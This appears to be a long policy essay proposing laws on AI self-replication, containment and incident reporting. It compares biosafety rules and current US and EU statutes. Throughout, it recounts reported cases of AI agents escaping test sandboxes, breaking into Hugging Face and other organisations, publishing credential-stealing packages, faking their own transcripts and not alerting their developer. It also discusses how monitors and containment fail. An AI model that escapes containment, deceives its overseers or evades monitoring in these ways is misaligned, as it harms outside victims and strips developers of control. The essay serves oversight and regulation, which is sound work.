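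A regulator can only judge an escape attempt by seeing the instructions the agent was given. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left out the specific prompt. The law should require developers to keep the prompt, the agent's permissions and the full transcript of any run in which an attempt occurs. Testers can then repeat the run without the phrase suspected of prompting the attempt and see whether it recurs.

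American federal courts ask a similar question when a defendant claims entrapment. If the police induced the crime, the defendant can avoid conviction unless he was already predisposed to commit it. That defence exists largely to restrain the police. Nobody needs similar protection from people who test AI models, so a strong invitation to escape should make an attempt weaker evidence, but not inadmissible.

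### The incentive not to look

The common law on dogs is in some ways a closer model than the law of attempt. A keeper traditionally faces stricter responsibility once he knows that his dog has a dangerous tendency. An earlier lunge that injured nobody can be enough to show the tendency, and nobody has to prove what the dog intended. The weakness is that a keeper may be better off not knowing about the tendency, because the stricter responsibility depends on that knowledge.

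AI developers have far more control over what they know. The monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on OpenAI's July tests. An internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, and a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. None of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI, and only a handful considered doing so.

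These look like ordinary mistakes, but a law that made every discovered attempt expensive would give other companies a reason to make the same mistakes. Suppose a close review of past runs costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding an attempt, which would lead to a halt costing $20 million and a $30 million fine. Doing the review then costs the developer $6 million on average. If a developer that skips the review has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty for skipping it would have to exceed $120 million to make the review cheaper.

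A safe harbour, which protects people from punishment if they meet set conditions, can reduce this problem. American aviation has used one since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. If an AI law waived the $30 million fine for escape attempts that developers found and disclosed themselves, looking for them would cost $3 million on average, and the penalty for not looking would only have to exceed $60 million.

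The safe harbour should not waive the halt, because the agents are equally dangerous whoever finds the attempt. Developers will therefore still have a reason not to look for attempts, so the law also needs a duty to monitor that applies whether or not anyone has found one. OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and testing that gives tools to models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. A statute could set a similar minimum and treat a developer that ignores an alarm as if it knew of the attempt.

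Outside investigators need protection as well. METR acknowledges that its team worried about discouraging companies from inviting researchers in after serious incidents. It says this worry affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A developer that can choose whether to admit investigators has some influence over what they write. If the safe harbour required an outside investigation of serious attempts, investigators would have less reason to worry about whether they would be invited back.

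A developer should receive the protection only if it disclosed promptly, preserved its records, halted where the law required it, and had not ignored an earlier warning. OpenAI could probably have met those conditions in late May if it had stopped the runs and disclosed what its team had seen. It could not have met them in July, because by then it had restarted the tests two days after finding an administrator-level break-in on its own package server, and Hugging Face discovered the next intrusion before OpenAI did.

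## Setting containment duties, with rules for organisms and nanotechnology as models

A developer whose model meets the legal definition needs specific duties, because an order to "contain the model" is too vague to obey or enforce. Biologists have had more exact rules since the 1970s, because the organisms they alter can also escape and multiply. Engineers later drafted similar rules for self-copying machines that nobody has yet built.

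### From Asilomar to a limit on survival

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some of this work, and in February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume it. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk, and they described four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to isolated rooms with air locks. They put off a few experiments that no available containment seemed to make safe.

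They also wanted a barrier inside the organism. If researchers grew the new DNA in bacteria too delicate to live outside the laboratory, any that escaped would probably die. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, issued guidelines in 1976 that used both barriers.

The current guidelines (NIH, 2024) set four biosafety levels for laboratories and two grades for weakened bacteria. Bacteria reach the higher grade only if no more than one cell in 100 million preserves the added DNA, either by surviving or by passing it to another organism, under laboratory conditions that imitate nature. *Appendix I. Biological Containment*, the 2002 text of this part of the guidelines, set the same limit.

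This is a legal threshold on persistence, and an AI statute could copy much of the procedure around it. Applicants for the higher grade send NIH data on how well the bacteria survive, how often the DNA spreads, and whether the weakness is stable over time. In some cases NIH may ask for results from feeding the bacteria to animals or human volunteers. The NIH director certifies each combination of bacterium and added DNA carrier, and can withdraw the certificate. The certificate does not cover modified versions, so an equivalent certificate for an AI model would lapse when somebody fine-tuned the model.

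The numerical limit itself does not transfer well to AI because it is a rate per cell. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so 10,000 could survive a spill of the whole litre even if the culture met the limit. NIH has separate physical rules for cultures above 10 litres. A rate per agent would be just as incomplete for a developer that runs a million agents.

The limit is also far easier to test in bacteria. Showing a rate below one in 100 million at 95% confidence takes about 300 million independent trials without a failure. A third of a millilitre of bacterial culture contains that many cells. At the $1,000 per agent suggested earlier, an AI developer would need $300 billion to run as many trials. Any limit for models will therefore have to be much looser, and containment will depend more on the barriers around them.

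NIH is now replacing the guidelines. Under the draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), researchers and a local committee would choose biological containment based on their risk assessment. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final policy for autumn 2026, so a drafter should check whether the old limit still applies before citing it as current law.

The guidelines bind institutions as a condition of their funding (NIH, 2026). Frontier AI companies do not depend on research grants, so a containment duty for them needs a statute.

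### Containment in tiers

At the highest biosafety level, everything that leaves the laboratory passes through a steriliser, an airlock or a disinfectant tank. Staff shower on the way out. Builders seal every pipe and cable hole, and drains have traps filled with disinfectant. The air supply is interlocked with the exhaust, so a fault should never push air outwards.

Two of these ideas would have helped OpenAI in July 2026. Treating every opening as part of the containment barrier would have extended containment requirements to the package server through which its agents got out. An interlock would have prevented the tests from running without monitoring, and a rule could require agents to stop whenever monitoring stops.

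The three findings proposed earlier for graded duties could lead to containment like this:

| Finding | During training, testing and internal use | At release |
|---|---|---|
| One-gap estimate above 50% | Log outgoing connections and list every copy of the weights | No extra restriction |
| At least a 20% chance of leaving a lasting copy | Connect only to approved addresses, cap outgoing data, stop agents if monitoring fails | Permit needed to publish the weights |
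| Reproduction number above one | The same, with no route to the internet during hacking or replication tests, and two people to approve any movement of the weights | No publication of the weights; customers get access in stages |

A cap on outgoing data works best for large models. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data with such a cap. At 10 gigabytes a day, it would take 156 days to copy Kimi K3's files to an outside server and 12 days to copy a 119-gigabyte model. An OpenClaw agent's text files could be copied immediately.

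Within limits, the NIH lets researchers relax one barrier if they strengthen another. Work that calls for the highest biosafety level can use equipment from the level below if the bacteria have been weakened one grade more than required, but the building and working practices must still meet the highest level. A developer with good evidence that its model cannot replicate could similarly drop one control and keep the rest.

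The draft NIH policy makes containment easier to raise than to lower. A local committee can require stricter containment on its own, but a first request to relax it for the more dangerous disease agents must go to NIH. The committee must include at least two people with no other tie to the institution, and its approvals last three years at most. For AI, a six-month limit on approvals would better fit the pace of change.

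Researchers who combine genes from several sources must start by assuming that each gene will work as it did in its original host. The equivalent default for AI would be to assume that a new model can do whatever its predecessor could, until tests show otherwise.

### Registers of holders

Separate American rules cover what the law calls select agents, the pathogens and toxins that a terrorist might want. They apply regardless of who funds the work. A laboratory must register before it possesses a listed agent, the FBI screens the people with access, and officials approve each transfer. The government can exempt a weakened strain, but the rules apply again if somebody restores its virulence.

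An AI regulator could keep a similar register of everyone who holds the weights of a closed model above the 20% line, including cloud companies that host it. The list would be short, and a developer could send the weights only to someone on it. A model would come back under the rules if someone restored a removed ability by fine-tuning.

Inventories are a weaker check on model weights than on vials of organisms. An inventory can reveal that a vial is missing, but not that a thief took a drop to grow more. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a register of weights would have to rely on records of who opened the files and how much data was transferred out. Once a developer publishes the weights, a register of holders is no longer useful.

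### Contained use and release

The European Union regulates laboratory work with genetically modified organisms and their release under separate laws. Directive 2009/41 covers the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms and sorts it into four risk classes. Users must notify the authorities before starting low-risk work in new premises, and need consent for the two highest classes. Directive 2001/18 covers deliberate release, from field trials to products on sale. An applicant needs consent and an environmental risk assessment even if the organism looks harmless. The directive favours a step-by-step approach, increasing the scale and loosening containment only if the previous step went well. Consent to sell a product lasts at most ten years.

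Offering a model to customers over the internet is closer to contained use, because the company can still cut them off, while publishing its weights is a release. A permit system could first limit a model to the company's own staff, then allow a few customers, then general access, and only then publication of the weights, with a set period of monitored use at each stage.

This sequence has a gap at the last step, because customers use the model with safeguards that anyone who downloads it could remove. An application to publish the model would therefore need separate tests, run with the safeguards off and after fine-tuning.

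Open-weight developers could object that a permit might take months while a foreign competitor publishes an equivalent model. They would be right when models of the same ability are already public, because a refusal would then prevent very little. The authority should refuse a permit only if the new model is clearly better at replicating itself than models anyone can already download.

Gene drives resemble published model weights more closely than modified crops do. A gene drive biases inheritance so that a gene spreads through a wild population faster than it normally would, so a small release could in principle alter a species in several countries. Campaigners wanted a moratorium, but in 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that governments should consider a release only after a case-by-case risk assessment and with measures to manage the risk. They also called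 for seeking the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities where appropriate.

The decision carries no penalties, and the United States has never joined the convention. American funding rules are stricter in practice. NIH requires at least Biosafety Level 2 for gene drive research, and NIH (2024) said that it did not support research involving field release.

An AI permit could borrow the idea that people outside the developer's country have a stake. Before a developer publishes a model above the threshold, the authority could notify other governments and consider their objections. This duty is modest, but a stronger one would need a treaty.

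### Dependence on a supplied ingredient

One bacterium that NIH certified, the *E. coli* strain chi-1776, could not build its cell wall without a chemical that the laboratory supplied. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, proposed the same safeguard for machines after a 1999 workshop in Monterey, California. Its guidelines include the principle that "artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". They suggest making machines depend on an artificial "vitamin" not found in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. They also suggest termination dates and records of every replication.

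Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, treat broadcast control as a main route to a safe design. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, defines an autonomous replicator as one that contains both the equipment to build a device like itself and the instructions for doing so. A machine that receives its instructions by broadcast does not contain them, so it stops building when the broadcast stops. The guidelines were voluntary and concerned machines that did not exist, so they are evidence of good design thinking but not of success in practice.

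Copies of a scaffold that call a commercial model already depend on a kind of broadcast control. A developer could protect the weights in a similar way by encrypting them and sending a new key every 30 days only to secure chips in approved data centres. Stolen files would be unreadable, and a running copy would stop when its key expired.

This safeguard is weaker for an AI agent than for a bacterium, because an agent can copy a key but a bacterium cannot copy the nutrient it lacks. If one key leaked from the secure chip, the agent could unlock the weights for good. Secure hardware can also shut out the wrong people. For example, tee_hee_he's developers used it to hide an agent's passwords from themselves. An agent may also find a substitute for whatever it depends on, so testers should cut off the supply to check whether it can, just as they would cut off a human helper.

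Eric Drexler's writing in the 1980s made runaway nanomachines famous. In their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that the danger was avoidable because useful manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. A factory can use specialised tools to make parts for more factories. Jacobstein writes that a machine taken out of such a factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, says that runaway replication would require five capabilities, including mobility, in one small package, and a manufacturer has no commercial reason to combine them.

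Much the same is true of commercial agents. An agent that handles invoices does not need to read its own weights, and a separate control program can start extra copies when demand rises. The law could forbid a company to give one agent all three of access to its own weights, a means of payment and the power to start servers, unless a person approves every use of at least one of them. Some firms could then no longer let an agent run their servers unattended. The rule would also not remove the risk that an agent uses credentials nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did.

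### Mirror bacteria and the option of not building

Biologists are debating whether to build mirror bacteria at all. Proteins and DNA have a handedness, like gloves, and all known life uses the same version of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite versions. In December 2024, an international group warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) recounts. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* puts the group at 38 scientists.

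Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. In November, Nield (2026) still called them hypothetical in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*. BBC Science Focus calls the technical obstacles insurmountable for now, but quotes a UN scientific board's finding that laboratories have already built enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists behind the warning believe no one is currently trying to make mirror bacteria. Some of these scientists had been working towards it but stopped.

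One reason to doubt the danger is that mirror bacteria might starve, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. The scientists reply that the bacteria might spread anyway because they would lack predators, and that someone could engineer them to eat more. Settling the question would require making mirror bacteria, which the scientists want to prevent.

ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization objected to self-replicating mirror organisms but left room for work on mirror molecules, that a UNESCO committee recommended a moratorium on mirror cells, and that two funders refuse to pay for mirror organisms. The harder disagreement is over earlier research that would make a mirror cell easier to build. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) would begin with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments,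 and postpone regulating the enabling technologies until after more discussion. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) calls for work on laws and treaties in parallel, because these take so long, and treats countermeasures as a limited fallback.

American funding policy has a precedent for outright prohibition. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* describes a ban on two categories of federally funded research, including dangerous gain-of-function work, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful.

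The case for restraint is strong for mirror bacteria because they do not exist yet and useful mirror-image molecules can be made without them. Restraint comes too late for self-copying models in general, since some open-weight models can already copy themselves. But a legislature could still forbid people to build and release an agent designed so that nobody can stop it, such as one with sole control of its money, passwords and hosting. Ordinary businesses have little use for such an agent. A prosecutor could prove the design from the code and launch instructions, which is easier than proving what a model can do. The ban would cover projects such as Automaton if their agents really were beyond their creator's control, but it would not prevent an accidental escape.

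### Where the analogy breaks

AI agents differ from organisms more in how they travel than in how fast they copy themselves. *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, faster than any agent in Palisade's tests copied itself. But a bacterium needs wind, water or a host to reach another continent, while Palisade's chain of copies crossed three continents in under three hours. Border quarantine cannot stop a file transfer, so containment has to work at the developer's own network.

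Planning weakens the analogy more. A survival rate of one in 100 million is a useful measure for bacteria because they do not search for a way out. An AI agent may try many approaches, keep the one that works and share it with other agents, as hundreds did before the attack on Hugging Face. One discovery can then make a rare success common. An AI containment test therefore needs skilled people trying to help the agent escape, as well as a long series of ordinary runs.

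Organisms also face limits that software does not. Wild bacteria usually outcompete weakened laboratory strains, and a population stops growing when its food runs out. A shortage of suitable machines similarly limits AI agents, but probably not for long. Stored weights do not weaken with age, and a developer that weakened the skills needed for replication would have a worse product to sell.

Released organisms can be as hard to recall as published weights, and a gene drive might be harder. But biologists can make some organisms, such as sterile insects, that die out on their own. A developer can set the access keys for a closed model to expire, but cannot enforce an expiry date on published weights, because anyone with the files can alter them.

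Software also has some advantages over organisms. A developer can record everything an agent does, restart it from the same point and test a barrier thousands of times, none of which a microbiologist can do with an escaped cell. Strict monitoring duties are therefore more reasonable for AI than for a biology laboratory.

The scientists at Asilomar expected to relax their rules as they learned more, and NIH did so. It now exempts many experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Earlier experiments were a useful guide to later ones because the strain stayed much the same. A new AI model may be able to do things that its predecessor could not, so years without an escape are weak grounds for moving it to a lower tier.

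## Reporting stolen or escaped weights and loss of control

A regulator can search for copies, warn possible victims or order a shutdown only if someone tells it that containment has failed. California has required developers to report some incidents since January 2026. The EU also requires reports for the largest models, New York's requirement takes effect in January 2027, and Congress has several proposals. These laws and proposals differ most in which events they cover, and some leave out the events that matter most for replication.

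### How a reporting duty works

A reporting duty specifies which events must be reported, which company must report them, which office receives the report, the deadline and the required contents. It should also assign that office a follow-up task, such as investigating or warning others.

The reporting deadline depends on when the clock starts. Suppose a developer's logs show on Monday that 400 gigabytes went to an unknown server. On Thursday an engineer works out that the files were weights, and a week later the company learns that one of its own agents sent them. California's SB 53, in the text published by Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident, so the developer could argue that the 15 days began on the last of those dates. The July text of the federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would be stricter, giving the developer 72 hours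 after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident occurred. The 72 hours would start by Thursday, even if the developer avoided drawing that conclusion.

Short reporting deadlines matter more for an agent that copies itself than for most accidents. If each copy takes an hour, as assumed earlier, the agent could make 72 copies in a row before a 72-hour deadline and 360 before a 15-day deadline.

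Early reports will often be wrong. OpenAI's first account of why its agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, differed from METR's later one. The law should therefore require a brief first notice and later corrections. SB 53 makes an amended report optional. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to providing an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

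| Text | Events | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Theft of weights or loss of control that injures or kills; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Developers of frontier models, to the state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | The office reviews the report and publishes a yearly anonymised summary |
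| RAISE Act as amended | Apparently close to California's list | Developers of frontier models, to New York State | 72 hours | A new state office oversees developers and reports yearly |
| EU Article 55, with guidelines and Code | "Serious incidents", which the guidelines extend to serious cybersecurity breaches | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the European AI Office | "Without undue delay"; five days for a breach, under the Code | Updates and a final report, under the Code |
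| FRONTIER Act | July text: theft of weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, some deception | Developers of frontier models, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours; 24 hours, to law enforcement, if death or serious injury is imminent | July text bars new state reporting duties; the later revision leaves stronger state laws in place |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incidents, with loss of control among the grounds for a shutdown | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI | None reported | Homeland Security can order the company to slow or shut down the model |

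The penalties vary more than the deadlines. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. The EU can fine the same company up to 3% of revenue, or $15 million. The FRONTIER Act's July text would allow fines of $1 million for each day of a violation, so a company that failed to report for a month could be fined $30 million. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the limit would be $20 million a day, or $600 million for the month, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

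### The injury condition in California and New York

According to the definitions on Counsel Stack, SB 53 treats the theft of a frontier model's weights as a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the same condition applies to loss of control. The other two categories are also narrow. One covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

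The legislature narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one change limited some incident categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". This has some advantages, since an injury is easier to establish than a risk and the state does not have to review reports of harmless incidents.

For stolen weights, though, the condition defeats much of the purpose of reporting. If thieves take a model in January and use it in an attack that injures someone in September, the duty to report arises in September at the earliest, after the thieves have had eight months to copy the files. The developer must also learn that the attackers used its model, which may be impossible once somebody has fine-tuned it. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the San Francisco Public Press that the theft itself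 should be a "huge, huge red flag", because the injuries follow from it.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's SB 53. It covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Theft of a dangerous model's weights would probably have met that test. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that modelled the act on SB 53, apparently including its injury condition. New York would therefore receive reports of much the same events as California, but sooner.

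### "Serious incident" and "loss of control"

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but lawmakers wrote the definition of that term for AI systems, which are models set up for some use. They added the rules on models later, after ChatGPT appeared, without adapting the definition. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

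None of these categories clearly covers a theft of weights. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that "property" here means physical objects. The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, such as "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters and cyberattacks". The bracketed "self" suggests that this includes a model exfiltrating its own weights.

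The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, and the Code of Practice is voluntary. LawAI argues that a court should still follow them, because EU courts consider a provision's purpose as well as its wording, and this duty exists to keep the regulator informed of systemic risks. That argument is persuasive, but a company fined for not reporting a theft could reasonably argue that the Act's definition did not cover it.

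The FRONTIER Act's July text solves the problem of stolen weights by dropping the injury condition. It also drops the condition for loss of control, but defines that only as "Loss of control of such model". The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* repeats the phrase without explaining it. A court could read the phrase narrowly, to mean that the developer cannot stop the model, or broadly, to mean that the model has gone beyond any limit its developer set. Almost nothing has qualified so far under the narrow reading, but an agent that opens a forbidden folder might qualify under the broad one. With $1 million a day at stake, a cautious company would report far too much, and a bold one would report nothing and defend the narrow reading in court.

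### Three events under each text

Three cases illustrate the differences. In the theft case, people copy a closed model's weights and nobody is hurt. In the self-copying case, a model sends its own weights to an outside server, and the developer finds and deletes the copy the same day. In the Hugging Face incident, agents broke in, but nobody has reported that they copied any weights.

| Text | Theft without injury | Model copies itself and is caught | Hugging Face incident |
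|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not reportable | Only if it deceived the developer and showed increased catastrophic risk | Probably not reportable |
| RAISE Act as amended | Probably not reportable | Probably as in California | Probably not reportable |
| EU | Reportable under the guidelines if serious | Reportable under the guidelines if serious | Reportable under the guidelines, and OpenAI did report it |
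| FRONTIER Act, July text | Reportable | Reportable, since the weights left without authorisation | Depends on the meaning of "loss of control" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not among the grounds for shutdown that Politico lists | Probably a loss-of-control scenario | Probably a loss-of-control scenario |

The exclusion for safety evaluations in California's SB 53 applies only to the law's deception category, and only to tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test in the Hugging Face case was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, although the broadcaster KQED reports that it does. Some of the agents successfully faked their own transcripts, and OpenAI might have had to report the faking if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, though a developer can nearly always dispute whether it did.

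Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control because it could always have turned off its own machines. One could reply that for more than a week it did not know there was anything to turn off. If the incident counted as a loss of control, the reporting deadline would have been 22 July, three days after the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. It is harder to say whether the alarm of 27 June had already given OpenAI enough facts for a reasonable belief that something similar was happening.

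The last two results for the AI Kill Switch Act are based on the grounds for a shutdown, which may differ from the incidents a company must report. Those grounds also include attempts to hide capabilities or evade shutdown orders, and conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

Some escapes would go unreported even with good definitions of these terms. An agent that carries only its instructions and memory to a stranger's server takes no weights with it. An open-weight model that copies itself copies only files that are already public. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, so they probably miss the small models that have replicated in experiments. The July text would let the Under Secretary raise this figure but not lower it. Both texts also put the reporting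 duty on the developer alone. If the invoice agent in the earlier example escaped, the firm running it would have no duty to tell anyone, though it would probably notice first. A replication law should put the same duty on whoever was running the agent.

### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use their most capable models internally for months before release, and some models are never released. SB 53 covers models in internal use, and an incident report must state whether the incident involved such use. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries may reveal problems that fall outside the law's definition of an incident, but LawAI points out that they contain only what the developer chose to assess.

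The FRONTIER Act's July text provides for similar quarterly summaries. But its definition of a foundation model requires that someone make the model available or use it in interstate or foreign commerce. A developer might argue that a model still in training meets neither condition.

The European position is weaker, because the AI Act applies mainly to models on the EU market. Two models were involved in the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model, and OpenAI meant to release only Sol. It released Sol on 9 July, after the agents had reached the internet but before they broke into Hugging Face's servers. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a report omitting the research model would not have contained the "relevant information" that Article 55 requires.

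If this is right, the duty to report depended partly on a release date, and the same attack by unreleased models alone might not have triggered it. LawAI would extend reporting to internal models that have a foreseeable and substantial impact in the EU, though it is unsure whether the Act allows this. For replication, that is the right approach, because a copy running on a server in Frankfurt is equally hard to stop whether or not its developer sells the model in Germany.

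### California's attempt to widen its definition

California began to reconsider its law within a year. In September, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The Governor also asked about a kill switch for frontier models and placing independent verifiers inside laboratories.

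LawAI responded with proposed amendments. Its main proposal replaces the injury condition with a list of events that developers would report whether or not harm results:

- unauthorised access to, changes to or removal of unreleased weights;
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls;
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model;
- damage to or disruption of critical infrastructure.

The list names events that investigators can observe directly, which is an improvement on the phrase "loss of control". It would cover the theft, the self-copying model and the Hugging Face incident. A separate duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures would make it harder for a developer to avoid reporting by not looking. The state could add categories by regulation. The reporting duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, whatever their size, which matters because nobody outside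 OpenAI can confirm that its research model exceeded the 10^26 threshold.

LawAI's other amendments concern what happens after a report. SB 53 currently requires a developer to give only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether it involved internal use. The law gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand a technical investigation. The amendments would let the office compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts and publish its findings. Developers would have to keep evidence for five years and send quarterly reports on catastrophic risks, with an update within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially.

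The state published its recommendations on 18 November. They include expanded incident reporting, verified plans for containing and shutting down models, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The summary gives no new wording for the definition, which would decide most cases. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

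California's choice will affect other states. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The report presents the law as a way to gather evidence while lawmakers are still unsure what to require, and says California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. An injury condition works against that purpose because it hides most of the evidence until somebody is hurt.

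Congress could have blocked these changes by passing the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from adding new incident-reporting duties and set a broader national definition than California's. Trahan's later revision would not override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues, so California could go ahead with the changes.

### The European investigations

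The EU has gone furthest in following up the summer's incidents. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Anthropic, whose model had broken into three outside organisations during testing, and OpenAI handed over documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

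Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing a Bloomberg article, that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies.

The legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, because both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies that broadly. The Commission has a decent argument, since the Act requires providers of these models to carry out adversarial testing, and it would be odd if the required tests fell outside the rules on risk. The argument is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about to go on sale, than for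 a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

OpenAI's record also shows how much reporting depends on a company's own interpretation of the duty. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office but not an episode in May, when its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software repository. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI adds that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian government health portal.

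### Near misses and too many reports

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an agent trying to send out its weights and being blocked by a firewall. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that "did or could have caused harm" as incidents. The argument for reporting near misses is that they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. A regulator that had heard in May about RubyGems and the use of strangers' Hugging Face credentials could have asked how supposedly isolated agents kept reaching the internet. It might also have filed the reports and done nothing, so the power to investigate matters as much as the duty to report.

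The main objection is the number of reports. Suppose a developer runs a million agents a day and one run in 10,000 includes a blocked attempt to get past a control. The developer would file 36,500 reports a year, and reviewing them at an hour each would take about 18 full-time officials for that company alone. Heavy penalties for failing to report increase the number further. American financial firms, which face such penalties over suspicious transactions, filed about 4.6 million reports in 2023, far more than investigators could follow up.

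LawAI's category for circumventing controls could have this effect if it covers every agent that gets around a permission setting. Its suggestions for near misses are more selective. In Europe, they would cover near misses that show a material increase in a model's systemic risk. In California, they would cover near misses and any other event that the developer thinks bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. Relying on the developer's opinion makes the duty clear to honest companies, but the duty would be almost impossible to enforce against a company that said it saw nothing material.

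Grading escape attempts by how far the agent got, as suggested earlier, would be a better filter. Attempts that stay inside the sandbox could go into a quarterly count, broken down by type and model, so officials would notice a sudden rise. An agent that reaches the developer's other systems would require an individual report within 15 days. The 72-hour deadline would apply when weights leave the places where their owner keeps them, when an agent reaches an outsider's systems, or when an agent runs where the responsible person cannot stop it. If a copy may still be running, the first notice should come within 24 hours, even if it contains little more than the model's name and last known address.

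### Secrecy and self-incrimination

Developers have good reasons to want their reports kept confidential, since a report may describe an unfixed flaw or reveal to rivals how a model was trained. SB 53 exempts reports from California's public records law, and the FRONTIER Act's July text would limit access to officials who need to know. The public would get anonymised yearly totals, which won't reveal much when only a handful of companies report.

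Other developers also need to know about flaws that affect them. If two companies use the same package server and one finds that its agents can escape through it, the other is exposed until it hears about the flaw. SB 53 lets the state pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to the second company. LawAI proposes allowing confidential alerts to developers with the same weakness. The EU can also share some of what it learns with American regulators, so they might hear about an incident that California's law doesn't cover.

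Neither SB 53 nor the July text requires the developer to tell the owner of the machine where a copy is running. That owner may be the only person who can switch the copy off. A replication statute should require the developer to warn the owner immediately if the developer can identify them, and should not let confidentiality delay the warning.

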